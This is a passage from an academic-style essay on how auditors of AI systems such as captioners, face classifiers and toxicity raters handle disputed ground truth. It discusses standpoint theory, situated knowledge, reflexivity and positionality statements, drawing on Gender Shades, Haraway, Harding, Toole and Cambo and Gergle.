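Readers can even correct the paper without knowing anything about its authors. It defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of faces classified as female that were not female, but its figures do not fit that definition. The collection contains about 566 women and 704 men, and Microsoft's error rates are 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. If these are the shares of each group that the program misclassified, they amount to about 61 women and 18 men, or 6.2% of everyone, close to the paper's overall figure of 6.3%. On the same assumption, about 96.5% of the faces classified as female were women, which is the number the paper lists as the true positive rate. The paper seems to have swapped the names of the two measures. The finding about darker women still holds and is easier to understand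 with the correct definition.

Buolamwini and Gebru offered the portraits for download, so the companies could test their own programs on them, whatever they thought of the auditors. However, a later test would use newer versions of the programs, so a lower error rate would not show that the 2017 figures were wrong.

The history of the audit also shows how much universalists can miss by leaving discovery to chance. An earlier evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. Even if its method had been flawless, the evaluation would have missed this result.

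### Philosophers' objections to feminist epistemology

Feminist epistemology studies how gender and other aspects of social position affect what people know and whose claims others believe. Some philosophers think the project confuses how people arrive at a claim with what justifies it. Haack (1993), in *Knowledge and Propaganda*, found the name as incongruous as "Republican epistemology". She saw no evidence that women have special insight into the theory of knowledge, and she thought its problems were hard for both sexes.

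Haack also rejected the idea that oppressed people know better because they are oppressed. If they did, she argued, the people who know best would be the most oppressed, some of them men, rather than the well-educated Western women who mostly make the claim. She added that oppression is more likely to be a disadvantage, since oppressors control much of the information that reaches the people they oppress. Her point is fair about information in general, but it has less force for an audit of captions, where a woman in a sari knows what the garment is without relying on anyone else for the information.

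Feminists often argue that evidence never fully determines which theory to accept, so values must settle the choice. Haack answered that scientists who lack enough evidence should suspend judgement. She added that even if nobody can be free of prejudice, it does not follow that prejudice may properly decide between theories. She worried most about the suggestion that inquiry should be political, which she thought would encourage people to stop trying to find out how things are.

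Pinnick (1994), in *Feminist Epistemology*, examined Sandra Harding's arguments, which she considered the best available, and concluded that they do not escape relativism. If every standard of evidence merely reflects somebody's social position, then so does the standard by which a feminist account is better than a sexist one.

Defenders reply that these critics misread them. Elizabeth Anderson, one of the defenders, writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* that feminists want to improve objectivity by correcting sexist bias and inviting criticism from all sides. Those aims are incompatible with suppressing inconvenient evidence. She adds that the idea of a distinctively feminine way of thinking had only a brief and disputed following in the 1980s.

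On this account, the two sides are closer than they sound. Haack granted that feminist criticism had exposed badly supported theories and that competition between opposing prejudices can help science. She denied only that groups must therefore be represented in proportion, because the members of a group do not all think alike. Harding defends what she calls "strong objectivity".

They still disagree more about interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of feminists and conservatives who agree that divorce makes women poorer. Conservatives conclude that women are better off married, while feminists conclude that marriage leaves women badly placed if it ends. Waiting for more evidence before judging would not help, because the two groups already agree on the evidence.

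Haack's standard for sexism is also awkward to apply to audits. She holds that a theory is sexist against women only if it is both false and disadvantageous to them, and that causing offence is neither necessary nor sufficient. This makes sense for theories, which are supposed to be true, but the label "human" in the Google audit is true of everyone. Auditors who applied Haack's rule to labels would therefore have to reject the objection to "human" without considering its merits.

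### When researchers do not agree on the ground truth

*Gender Shades* could compare each output with a label that few people would dispute. In *Context and Symmetry in Auditing*, Harvey, Moss and colleagues (2026) audited motion capture, which has no such labels. In motion capture, cameras follow markers on a person's body and software infers the skeleton underneath. The paper defines ground truth as verifiable measurements of the real world against which auditors evaluate a system, but even the length of a forearm is debatable. One could measure either of two bones, which can't be reached in a living person without surgery, or the distance between points on the skin, which changes as the arm turns.

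Harvey and colleagues propose a contextual audit, in which auditors choose one use of a system, observe the people who use it, and produce inputs as those people do. Even a perfectly repeatable protocol can test conditions that never occur in practice. They cite research showing that judges rarely used one tool for predicting reoffending, and that audits of a child-welfare tool overstated its racial bias because caseworkers did not always follow it. For their own audit, they trained with practitioners at a New York University studio, then measured 24 people with both a tape measure and the studio's cameras. Twelve came back about a month later.

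Harvey and colleagues treated neither the cameras nor the tape measure as correct. They borrowed this principle, called symmetry, from the sociology of science, where researchers analyse rival claims in the same way whether or not they believe them. The two instruments disagreed more about shoulder width for people with narrower shoulders, and more about height for taller people. The cameras might be inaccurate, since developers built such systems largely on data from a few thin male bodies, but posture might equally have distorted the tape measurements. The disagreement did not vary significantly with sex, although 11 men and 13 women are too few to rule out a modest effect. Harvey and colleagues present these results as a guide to further tests, not as evidence of bias.

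They also admit that they were not expert operators and probably placed the markers less accurately than professionals would. Their results therefore reflect both the system and themselves, and they ask auditors to include a reflexive step that tries to separate the two. A universalist can accept this, because if several novices and several professionals measured the same people, the auditors could estimate how much of the disagreement came from the operator. The relevant trait of the auditor here is skill, which others can test and learn.

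Symmetry can also help with the sari captions. Suppose the auditor thinks "costume" is demeaning, but most of the women she asks consider it harmless. If she is right, the women may be so used to the word that they no longer notice it, and she could ask how they would react to a model that called a white gown a costume. If the women are right, her word list is too broad, and she could look for other harmless words on it.

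These tests may bring the two readings together. If they don't, the bone analogy no longer holds, because an X-ray could come closer to a bone's true length than either instrument did, and no equivalent measurement exists for an insult. The auditor can still report that the captions are demeaning by her definition and harmless according to most of the women, and anyone could rerun the work behind both results, but the protocol doesn't determine which result belongs in the title.

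## The view that knowledge is situated and some social positions see more

Universalists want to settle disputes about a label such as "costume" with tests that both the auditor and the brides could accept. Other researchers reply that anyone who designs such a test, including the auditor, does so from a social position. Many of them add that people with little power are better placed to understand some subjects than people with a lot of it.

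### Haraway's argument

Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, argued against two opposite accounts of science. In one, scientists describe the world as it is, from no particular place. In the other, which some sociologists of science defended, every scientific claim is a move in a struggle for power. Haraway, a historian of science trained in biology, had used such sociological arguments against sexist science. But she came to think that if scientific claims are only rhetoric, feminists have no reason to learn physics and no grounds for calling their own accounts better. She wanted to admit that history shapes every claim to knowledge while still aiming at "faithful accounts of a 'real' world".

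Haraway bases her answer on a long comparison with eyesight. She calls the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". One of her examples is a book for the National Geographic Society's centenary. It presented colour pictures of the outer planets as if they were snapshots, although technicians had assembled them from digital signals and enhanced the colours. Dogs, insects and spy satellites all see differently, depending on how their eyes or cameras work. Haraway concludes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". Being objective, in her sense, means knowing where one is looking from and through what instrument, and answering for what one sees.

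On this account, there is nothing wrong with the count of 46 captions, which the auditor obtained using 200 photographs, an English word list and one version of a model. She would be performing the god trick if she reported the count simply as how the model describes Indian brides. She makes herself answerable by saying where the photographs came from and letting a critic ask why "ethnic outfit" was not on the list.

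A universalist could accept much of this, since a published protocol like the one in *Gender Shades* serves the same purpose. But Haraway thinks ethics and politics are part of choosing an instrument, so for her, publishing the protocol only starts the argument about whether it was the right one.

Haraway also rejects the relativism that Pinnick accused feminist philosophers of. She calls it "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally", and therefore the mirror image of the god trick. An auditor who reports that some people mind the word "costume" and others don't, and that all readings are equally good, has avoided examining any of them. If the auditor commits to one reading, others can at least show her where it goes wrong.

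Haraway prefers the viewpoints of the oppressed because she thinks that people with little power have a decent chance of noticing when somebody passes off a partial view as a complete one. People who cite her for the idea that the oppressed see best often leave out her qualifications. She denies that these positions are "innocent". She argues that they need criticism and interpretation like any other, and that seeing from below takes skill, even for those who live there. She also warns against romanticising the views of less powerful people or claiming to speak from their position. "Identity, including self-identity, does not produce science; critical positioning does", she writes. In her view, nobody sees critically just by being a woman or a colonised person, since people do not fully understand even themselves.

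By this standard, the Google image-search audit states its authors' identities but not their positioning. To describe their positioning, they would have had to say which labels each of them could interpret, with what help, and who could correct them.

Haraway says less about how to settle a disagreement between two people who have both stated where they stand. She recommends a "conversation" in which the participants take account of who has power over whom, and insists that the people under study take an active part. This would favour asking the brides, as Harris asked about the shoes, but it leaves open what the auditor should conclude if she and the brides still disagree.

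### Harding's strong objectivity and Collins's outsider within

Standpoint theorists developed the preference for views from below into a method. They took the idea from the Marxist argument that workers can come to understand capitalism better than owners do, because they experience production directly and have an interest in knowing whom the system serves.

The philosopher Sandra Harding called her version "strong objectivity". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, she asks researchers to start from the lives of marginalised people and to keep criticising their own assumptions as they work. In effect, they should study themselves as closely as whatever they are researching. She argues that ordinary scientific checks begin too late, because a replication will repeat any assumption that everyone in the field shares. For example, rerunning the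 US government evaluation that left out Africa and the Caribbean would not have revealed the gap.

An example from the philosopher Terri Elliot, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how people's starting points affect what they notice. One person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while another, in a wheelchair, sees many stairs and no ramp. Suppose a captioning model describes photographs of such buildings as "the entrance to a library". The captions would pass an accuracy audit. But an auditor who started from the wheelchair user's problem would count how many captions mention the steps, and anyone could repeat her count.

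Harding expects this method to produce better accounts of powerful people's lives as well. In the sari audit, asking why a sari is a "costume" raises the question of what the white gown is. The auditor might then count how often captions describe a gown as "Western" or "traditional". If they almost never do, she has learned something about how the model treats gowns, which she had used only as a baseline.

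The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins used the term "outsider within" for people who belong to an institution but remain marginal in it, such as Black women academics in a university. They can compare what their colleagues take for granted with what they know from elsewhere. "Outsider" here means an outsider to the institution, not to the group that an output is about. An engineer who married in a sari and works on a captioning team might know both that the label set has no entry for "sari" and how her relatives would react to the word "costume". Most of her colleagues and relatives would know only one of these things.

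Collins also studied "controlling images", such as the Mammy, a Black servant devoted to her white employers, and the Jezebel, a temptress. These images make Black women's subordination look like the result of their own character. An auditor who knows about them, whether from experience or from Collins's books, has a reason to look more closely when an image generator keeps drawing Black women as cheerful housekeepers.

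Being an outsider within has drawbacks. The philosopher Uma Narayan pointed out that people who live in two worlds may keep them apart, or may imitate the dominant group and suppress the rest of themselves. The engineer may therefore say nothing about "costume", or may have trained herself not to notice it. Hundleby adds in *Thinking Outside-In* that people rarely develop a critical understanding from such experiences on their own. They need others with similar experiences, who can help them see what their cases have in common and will also disagree with them.

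### Three separate claims

*Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood* (Toole, 2023) divides standpoint theory into three theses, though critics and defenders often argue about it as if it were one claim.

According to the situated knowledge thesis, people's social identity and material circumstances affect what they experience, and so shape and limit what they know. The thesis does not imply that some people know better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lock, which is an obstacle to a thief and a comfort to the owner. It also notes that feminist philosophers do not apply the idea to simple facts such as 2 + 2 = 4. They therefore need not apply it to counting captions under agreed rules.

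The epistemic privilege thesis is that social disadvantage can bring an advantage in knowledge. Toole thinks philosophers have treated two versions of it as one. In the first, the advantage comes with a social location, as when a woman notices a sexist remark that her male colleagues miss. In the second, it comes with a standpoint, which would include understanding how such remarks affect her pay, her credibility and the design of her research.

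According to the achievement thesis, nobody has a standpoint automatically. People reach one through critical reflection, usually together. In the consciousness-raising groups of the women's movement, for example, women compared their experiences and looked for patterns in them. Hundleby credits feminism with concepts such as "sexual harassment" and "marital rape", which led to new evidence, including the finding that most rapists are acquaintances of their victims.

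The achievement thesis weakens Haack's objection that the theory would make the most oppressed people the best informed. Standpoint theorists can agree that this is absurd, because they do not think oppression alone makes people better informed. However, their reply makes the theory harder to test. If the women in the sari survey see nothing wrong with "costume", a critic can say that they have no advantage, but a defender can reply that they have not yet achieved a standpoint.

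### One claim about captions, spelled out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven things a complete standpoint theory must specify. The table applies the list to the claim that women who married in saris can judge better than others whether the word "costume" demeans them.

| What the theory must specify | A possible answer for "costume" |
|---|---|
| The social location | Women who married in a sari and live where few brides wear one |
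| The scope of the advantage | Whether English captions of wedding pictures demean the wearer |
| The aspect of the location that produces it | Having had strangers treat the garment as fancy dress |
| The ground, or what justifies the claim | They have heard the word in friendly and unfriendly uses and know what followed |
| The type of superiority | They find more of the demeaning captions and raise fewer false alarms |
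| The people they have an advantage over | Auditors who know the garment only from photographs |
| The way to reach the perspective | Experience plus discussion with other wearers; experience alone is not enough |

With the blanks filled in, the claim is much narrower than "Indian women know best". A woman in a town where every bride wears a sari might never have heard anyone call it a costume, and would then have no special insight into the English word. The claim also doesn't cover how often the word occurs or why the model produced it, and an engineer has the advantage on the second question.

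The claim in the row on superiority is hard to test, because an auditor who says that the women raise fewer false alarms needs some way of telling which captions really are demeaning. If she uses the women's own verdicts, they are right by definition, and if she uses somebody else's, she has assumed that the other person sees better. The philosopher Helen Longino made the same objection to standpoint theory in general, arguing that it offers no way to decide which standpoints are privileged without already relying on one. Others object that women are too varied a group to share a standpoint, since race and class change the form that sexism takes. According to the encyclopedia, many standpoint theorists have responded by giving up general claims of privilege and claiming only limited advantages on particular problems.

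A limited advantage is easier to check. The auditor could ask whether the women predict how other wearers will react to a new caption. Or she could show people the same wedding photograph, captioned either "a bride in a sari" or "a woman in a costume", and measure whether the second caption makes them take the ceremony less seriously. Neither test covers everything "demeaning" might mean, but either could show that the women were wrong, which is impossible when their own verdict is the standard.

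### Whether other people can acquire the advantage

Philosophers who accept that there is some advantage disagree about whether it is open to everyone. Lidal Dror argues that it mostly is, using the example of an imaginary white activist called Jane, which Walter and Mossner (2026) describe and criticise in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*. Jane has read practically everything there is to know about racism against Black Americans, including statistics, history and personal accounts, but she does not know how it feels to be its target. Dror thinks this matters little for understanding how racism works, because most claims about oppression concern how institutions and people treat others, and feelings do not make those claims true or false. Oppressed people tend to have more relevant experience and stronger motives to find out, but other people can gather the evidence and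 acquire the motive. Dror expects social scientists and historians who do systematic research to be the best placed of all.

Dror's argument suggests that a diligent auditor of any background could have produced *Gender Shades*, or could show that a hiring program rejects qualified Black applicants. It applies less clearly to the "costume" caption, which may demean a bride partly because of how she takes it. Dror accepts that some claims depend on people's feelings, but holds that everyone can use those feelings as evidence once people report them. An outsider could therefore audit demeaning captions if she asked the brides first. Motivation might be the bigger obstacle, since a company's own auditor could ask the same questions but has less reason to look for unwelcome answers.

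Toole defends privilege more strongly, by comparing it with expertise. In her example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill. If one gets $43 and the other $45, neither has a reason to trust her own answer more. But if one friend has drunk too much or has not seen the bill, the other has the advantage, because she reasons better or has more evidence. Toole argues that marginalised people can have both kinds of advantage over others when the subject is their own oppression.

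She then compares consciousness-raising with medical training, which gives doctors concepts that help them notice and interpret symptoms. Consciousness-raising can similarly give people the concept of "colourism", or prejudice in favour of lighter skin. Someone with this concept may notice that magazines put light-skinned Black actresses on their covers more often than dark-skinned ones. When auditing an image generator, they might also think to measure skin tone in the pictures it returns for "beautiful Black woman", which an auditor with only the categories "Black" and "white" would not think to do.

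Toole argues that consciousness-raising is necessary and sufficient for a privileged standpoint, and that belonging to the marginalised group is neither. A white man who has gone through consciousness-raising could therefore audit for colourism, while a Black woman who has not may be unable to. The comparison with doctors is weakest on verification, where auditors would most need it. Patients can check a doctor's training by her licence and her diagnosis by a blood-pressure reading, but Toole concedes that it is difficult to say what a standpoint is or who has reached one.

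Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, argues against the belief that privileged people cannot understand oppression they do not suffer. She traces it to two assumptions that some standpoint theorists make: that only marginalised people can achieve the relevant standpoint, and that everyone without it is bound to miss something important. As a counterexample, she compares two white feminists. Susan Brownmiller, in a 1975 book on rape, repeated the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists, as Angela Davis later pointed out. Gerda Lerner had already criticised that myth, and its harm to Black women, in 1972. Brownmiller's race helps explain her mistake but cannot have made it inevitable.

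Tilton still thinks that marginalisation helps, because it gives people evidence that social roles are enforced and not natural, a motive to examine those roles, and "friction" between stereotypes and what they know about themselves. Privileged people have to get these from others, by reading, listening and talking, and they can easily overestimate how much they have understood. But she thinks people can have a standpoint to different degrees, so a little of this work is better than none.

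If Tilton is right, a team with no Indian members could not justify leaving caste out of an audit by saying it is not theirs to judge. They would have to learn enough to include it, or admit that they chose not to. One case like Lerner's is enough to refute the claim that outsiders cannot know, but it does not show how many auditors in her position would do as well, which anyone hiring for an audit needs to know.

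Walter and Mossner defend the belief that Tilton attacks, at least for one kind of knowledge. They argue that some understanding of oppression consists in feeling and is not merely a conclusion drawn from it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Peter Goldie, a man knows from the temperature and the thickness of the ice that a frozen lake is dangerous. When he slips and hears the ice crack, he learns of no new danger, but he now thinks of it with fear, and Goldie holds that the content of his thought has changed. Walter and Mossner also cite the writer Julia Serano, who knew before her gender transition that men mistreated women, but felt she understood it only when men directed their fury at her.

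Their main argument is that women who have lived with sexual harassment recognise the whole pattern at once, so they can identify new cases that a man might miss. Whether a remark is harassment depends partly on how the person it is directed at experiences it, and harassment takes too many forms for any list of outward signs to cover. A man who has learned from women's accounts that groping and catcalling count may still not know what to make of "You have such a nice smile, you should use it more often!" On this argument, he can only keep adding items to his list, and he could not work out the rest alone if women stopped telling him things.

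Auditors do use word lists of this sort, as Wang and colleagues did, and these miss any insult that uses harmless words. Walter and Mossner's argument therefore suggests that auditors of any background can count known insults, but only people who have lived with the insults can reliably recognise new ones. It also suggests paying attention to what the philosopher Alison Jaggar called "outlaw emotions", such as a woman's unease at a compliment meant to please her. If a bride feels uneasy when she reads "a woman in a beautiful costume", the auditor has a reason to investigate, even if the bride cannot yet say what is wrong.

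This argument has two weaknesses when applied to audits. First, Walter and Mossner assume that outsiders can only work from a list, but people often learn to recognise things from examples, without a list or the relevant feelings. Immigrants, for instance, learn which remarks are rude in their new country. Second, many of the cues in their examples, such as a charged silence or a forced smile, occur face to face. A spreadsheet of captions contains none of these cues, so insiders may have less to go on there than in life. Walter and Mossner themselves accept that feelings are fallible and that a person can feel oppressed without being so.

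### What the theory predicts about audits

Jeong (2024), in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, argues that philosophers have stated the idea of epistemic advantage too vaguely, and restates it as the causal claim that social marginalisation makes people better at inquiry than they would otherwise be, at least on some subjects and under suitable conditions. This differs from the claim that a diverse group does better than a uniform one. A racially mixed team of auditors may find more harms than an all-white team because its members make different mistakes, even if none of them has an epistemic advantage.

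Different judgements are not enough to support the theory either. If women who married in saris mark more captions as demeaning than other raters do, they may be more perceptive or merely stricter. The table lists predictions of the theory and results that would count against each. "Independent check" means a test that takes neither group's verdict as correct, such as the experiment with two captions for one photograph.

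| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| People who have lived with a kind of mistreatment find harmful outputs of that kind that others miss, and an independent check confirms most of them | They find no more than others do, or most of their extra cases fail the check |
| Their advantage is limited to related subjects | They also mark more outputs as harmful on subjects with no connection to their experience |
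| Members of the group who have analysed their experience with others do better than members who have not | Analysis makes no difference, or only makes people mark more outputs of every kind |
| Less powerful groups predict the judgements of more powerful groups better than the reverse | Both predict equally well, or the more powerful group does better |
| Audits that start from problems that marginalised people describe reveal measurable harms that earlier audits missed | The new questions reveal no differences that other auditors can reproduce |

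The fourth prediction comes from the idea of double vision, which holds that people without power have to learn how the powerful think, while the powerful can ignore them. The philosopher Jingyi Wu has modelled a related mechanism in which a marginalised group learns more because it listens to everyone, while the dominant group listens only to itself.

A further experiment could help decide between the philosophers. Auditors could teach a group of outsiders through examples, histories and long conversations with insiders, then give both groups a kind of output that is new to them. If Dror, Toole and Tilton are right, the outsiders should improve and some should catch up. Walter and Mossner's argument implies that a gap will remain however much the outsiders learn. If the trained outsiders matched the insiders on the new output, that would be strong evidence against this argument. A lasting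 gap would be weaker evidence for it, since the training might have been too short.

Researchers who recruit people by nationality or gender test only a rough version of the theory. The blog post *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* suggests that social location could serve as a proxy for sources of advantage that can't be observed directly. In the sari audit, "Indian woman" would be a proxy for having heard strangers call one's wedding clothes a costume. If the proxy is poor, a real advantage may not show up in the results, so it would be better to ask participants about the experience itself.

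Defenders of the theory also have to say before the experiment who has achieved a standpoint, or they could explain away any failure afterwards. One way would be to randomly assign half of a group of women who married in saris to a series of discussions about how other people have described their clothes. All the women would then judge new captions, some of them harmless. If those who had joined the discussions also objected to more of the harmless captions, the discussions might have made them stricter without making them more perceptive.

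## The view that researchers should examine and declare their own position

Standpoint theorists hold that experience gives people an advantage only after they have reflected on it critically. Other researchers expect everyone who does research to be reflexive, including those who claim no special insight. Many of them also want researchers to publish what they learn about themselves so that readers can take it into account.

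### Reflexivity as a method

In *Toward Active Reflexivity* (2020), the political scientists Soedirgo and Glas treat reflexivity as work that continues throughout a project. They ask researchers to keep examining their own position, how the people they meet are likely to see it, and the assumptions behind both judgments. This means writing down expectations before an interview, comparing them afterwards with what happened, asking colleagues or participants for their views, and describing the process in the publication.

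An example from their fieldwork shows why they think one round of reflection is not enough. Jessica Soedirgo, a Christian of Chinese Indonesian descent, interviewed Sunni Muslims who had been complicit in campaigns against the Ahmadiyah, a small religious minority in Indonesia. She assumed that they would see her as an outsider and hide their real motives. When they told her that they objected to Ahmadis calling themselves Muslims and worshipping conspicuously, she at first took this for victim blaming. She concluded only after more reflection that these remarks explained why people felt threatened by a group that made up less than 1% of the population.

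Soedirgo's first mistake came from thinking about her position, because she applied a general rule about insiders and outsiders to people it did not fit. The auditor of the sari captions could make the same kind of mistake. She might decide that she must be underestimating the insult in "costume" because she has never worn a sari, and then compensate by counting every doubtful caption as demeaning.

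Authors most often practise reflexivity in public through a positionality statement, a short passage about their backgrounds and, ideally, how these affected the work. An auditor can keep a decision log, a dated record of each choice, the alternatives and her reasons. Aarie Glas kept similar notes on his interviews at ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. When he reread them, he realised that he had misunderstood what officials meant by "noninterference". Researchers can also ask raters to explain each label as they give it, before they forget why they chose it.

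### Two statements for one audit

Suppose the auditor of the sari captions publishes this statement:

> The author is a white British woman with a degree in computer science. She works at a European university and acknowledges that her background has shaped this research.

Or she could write:

> I first left "traditional wedding costume" out of the count because it reminded me of museum labels, which I find respectful. Two women who had married in saris read the captions and objected to that phrase more than to any other. I therefore report both counts, 46 captions if the phrase is included and 27 if it is not. I chose white gowns as the comparison for saris because I had worn one, and I tested no other garment.

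The first statement identifies the author but doesn't explain what difference her identity made. Some readers will assume that she missed insults an Indian auditor would have noticed, and others that she went looking for insults out of guilt. The statement gives them no way to test either guess. In *Disclosure without Engagement*, Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025) raise this concern about statements at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. They fear that readers who learn an author's identity but not its effects will fall back on stereotypes about the author's group. The brief remark on the authors' race and gender in the Google image-search audit carries the same risk.

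The second statement does not mention race, nationality or employer, but it gives a reader much more to check and dispute. The reader can see that one phrase accounts for 19 of the 46 captions, and that even without that phrase "costume" is far more common for saris than for gowns. The reader can also object that two women are very few, or that the auditor should have tried kilts. The auditor may be wrong about her own motives, since people often invent reasons for a choice after making it. But the two counts would still be valid even if the museum labels had nothing to do with her decision.

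A researcher's autobiography gives the reader a hint about where else to look. For example, an auditor who took her own wedding as the normal case may also have searched for photographs only in English. Apart from that, a universalist might be nearly right to say that only the counts matter and that they belong in the methods section without the autobiography.

### Cambo and Gergle's computational reflexivity

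One auditor can think hard about a few hundred captions, but some datasets contain more than a million labels from thousands of raters. Cambo and Gergle (2022), in *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity*, tried to extend reflexivity to data of this size. They define "model positionality" as a model's social and cultural position in relation to the people who build it, label its data and use it, and "computational reflexivity" as computational methods that help data scientists examine such positions, including their own.

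They demonstrated the idea on 159,686 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Ten raters from a pool of 3,591 had scored each comment from −2 (very toxic) to 2 (very healthy). The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.45, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considered the lowest acceptable value. Developers usually train a model on the most common score for each comment, so the training data omits the minority's scores.

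Cambo and Gergle grouped raters by how they rated instead of by gender or age. Earlier research had found that women agreed with one another about toxic comments less than men did, which makes it hard to speak of a single women's position.

The first step was to make raters comparable, since two of them had rarely scored the same comments. Cambo and Gergle used a topic model, software that finds words that tend to occur together, to describe each comment as a mixture of 13 topics. For each rater, they pooled the mixtures of all the comments the rater had scored −2, then those scored −1, and so on. This produced a table with a row for each topic and a column for each score, which they call an annotator fingerprint. To compare two raters, they wrote each table out as a list of numbers, a and b, and calculated the cosine similarity

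cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

This equals 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge. Two raters who scored none of the same comments would get similar fingerprints if, for example, both had scored arguments about wars as toxic and everything else as healthy.

The next step, "position mining", uses a clustering algorithm to look for groups of raters with similar fingerprints. It found two main clusters, of 1,730 and 900 people, and left more than 900 raters outside both. In one comment, an editor told another to shut up and called them a racist who was too xenophobic to understand acupuncture. The larger cluster scored the comment −2, and the smaller cluster scored it 1. Cambo and Gergle suggest that the larger cluster cared more about civility, while the smaller one tolerated rudeness from people who were trying to improve an article.

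They present this interpretation as uncertain, and a simpler one also fits. To find out what divided the clusters, they counted different kinds of words in all the comments that each rater had called toxic. Raters who called more comments toxic would tend to have higher counts for every kind of word. The 25 kinds that differed most between the clusters include swearing and ridicule, but also business, toys and driving, and the differences are all of similar size. The clusters may therefore differ mainly in how strictly their members rated comments, or in how many they rated.

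Cambo and Gergle also report that their clusters were much better separated than demographic groups (0.37 on a scale where 1 is best, compared with less than 0.02). This is weak evidence that the clusters matter more than demographic groups, because the algorithm searched for well-separated clusters in the same data.

In the third step, the data scientist also rates comments. Scott Cambo scored 97, ranging from ones on which the clusters agreed to ones on which they were far apart, and took notes. Cambo expected to land in the middle of the larger cluster but landed near its border with the smaller one. Cambo's explanation is that some editors quote another person's swearing to complain about it, and a rater who sees only the complaint cannot easily tell whether it is toxic. But the crowd had scored randomly chosen comments, most of them probably uncontroversial, so Cambo's fingerprint could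 look different simply because the comments differed. Cambo's notes are more informative than the position on the map. They record, for instance, that scoring some comments requires deciding which of two quarrelling editors is right.

Cambo and Gergle also made fingerprints for models. Models trained on one cluster's scores generally landed near that cluster. Models trained on everyone's scores could land near either cluster, depending on a setting that controls how closely a model fits its training data. The models that best predicted the most common score sat in a region with few raters, which could mean that the majority label represents a view hardly anyone holds. Cambo and Gergle warn against reading too much into these maps, because the maps reduce many dimensions to two.

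The method does not determine which cluster a content filter should follow. Cambo and Gergle say they prefer communities where users feel welcome and safe, even if the articles suffer somewhat. A developer who agreed could train the filter on the larger cluster's scores and document that choice. The auditor of the sari captions could use the third step on its own. She would label a sample of captions before seeing anyone else's labels, then publish hers beside theirs so that readers could see whether her view of "costume" was common or rare.

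### Asking raters to explain themselves

Cambo and Gergle infer raters' positions from their scores, whereas Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked the raters directly. They use a method they call reflexive annotating, in which raters explain how their position shapes a judgement as they make it. Thirty crowdworkers took part, and five later gave hour-long interviews.

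The raters first named their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had helped or hindered them in life. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for skincare, which the researchers had filled with cues about discrimination. Finally, they reread the advertisements, highlighted passages they found fair or unfair, attached tags such as "class" or "native language", and answered the question "How did my social identity shape this perception?"

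The answers contained information that a rating and a demographic profile would not have captured. One Black woman tagged a passage in the job advertisement with her gender and a passage in the skincare advertisement with her ethnicity. Of two women who read the phrase "the flawless fairness you truly deserve", one, who was unhappy with her skin, wrote that it made her feel good, while the other thought it implied she was not pretty enough. Neither was really judging whether the text was fair, and a score would not have shown this. Another woman called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who spoke the language perfectly.

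Every rater answered the same questions, so the study cannot show whether thinking about identity changed anyone's mind or whether rereading the text would have been enough. The central question was also based on the assumption that identity shaped the rating, and raters who had just listed their ethnicity, gender and ability may have supplied a connection because they were asked for one. One rater wrote about people on low incomes but chose the tag "gender".

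Reflexive annotating is also expensive. Raters took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, which comes to about £2.40 per text. At that rate, the 1.6 million ratings of the Wikipedia comments would cost about £3.8 million, although raters would probably speed up with practice. The exercise was also painful for one man, who remembered trying to fit in as a child, and it made a white woman feel guilty about her advantages. Others wrote almost nothing, in one case only the word "Women". Arzberger and colleagues suggest reserving the method for high-stakes or contested judgements.

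They interpret the very short answers as a choice to withdraw rather than a sign of misunderstanding, though answers given in confusion or haste would look the same. Their positionality statement would have been a good place to discuss that interpretation. In it, they specifically admit that none of them depends on crowd work for a living and that by buying workers' time they reproduce an imbalance of power. They also mention that most of them are white and several are women, "shaping how we consider fairness", but do not explain how.

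### How researchers use statements

Positionality statements became much more common at FAccT after the conference's chairs recommended them in 2024. Schroeder and colleagues analysed all the statements published there from 2018 to 2024. They found that some were thoughtful, but others disclosed an identity without discussing its effects, and in others, researchers used identity to excuse a choice of method. A team might write, for example, that it audited only English captions because its members speak English, when it could have hired a translator. Schroeder and colleagues also found little reflection on what it means to work for a technology company, which is surprising in a field that studies those companies' products.

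*WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) measured how far research at the FAccT conference concentrates on Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. In a positionality statement, its authors describe themselves as men from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy, writing in the United Kingdom, and list their research fields. They do not connect these details to any decision in their analysis of 416 papers.

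ACM FAccT's current guide for authors (2026) makes the statement optional and defines it as a summary of how the authors' background and experiences "inform or shape the work". Authors must leave it out of the version for anonymous review if it might identify them, so many reviewers will never see it and cannot ask for a better one. FAccT also tells authors to discuss the limitations of their methods in the main text. The second statement about the sari audit would not fit neatly in either place, because it uses the author's position to explain a limitation.

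Other fields show a similar pattern. Singh, Dechant and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Positionality in HCI*, reviewed positionality statements in eleven years of papers from CHI, a major conference on human–computer interaction, and surveyed 75 researchers. They concluded that many researchers treat the statements as a formality, that authors seldom discuss how their position influenced the research, and that statements often appear only in work on sensitive subjects. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) found statements in 23% of the papers it reviewed. Most were brief and did not explain how the authors' positions had affected the research.

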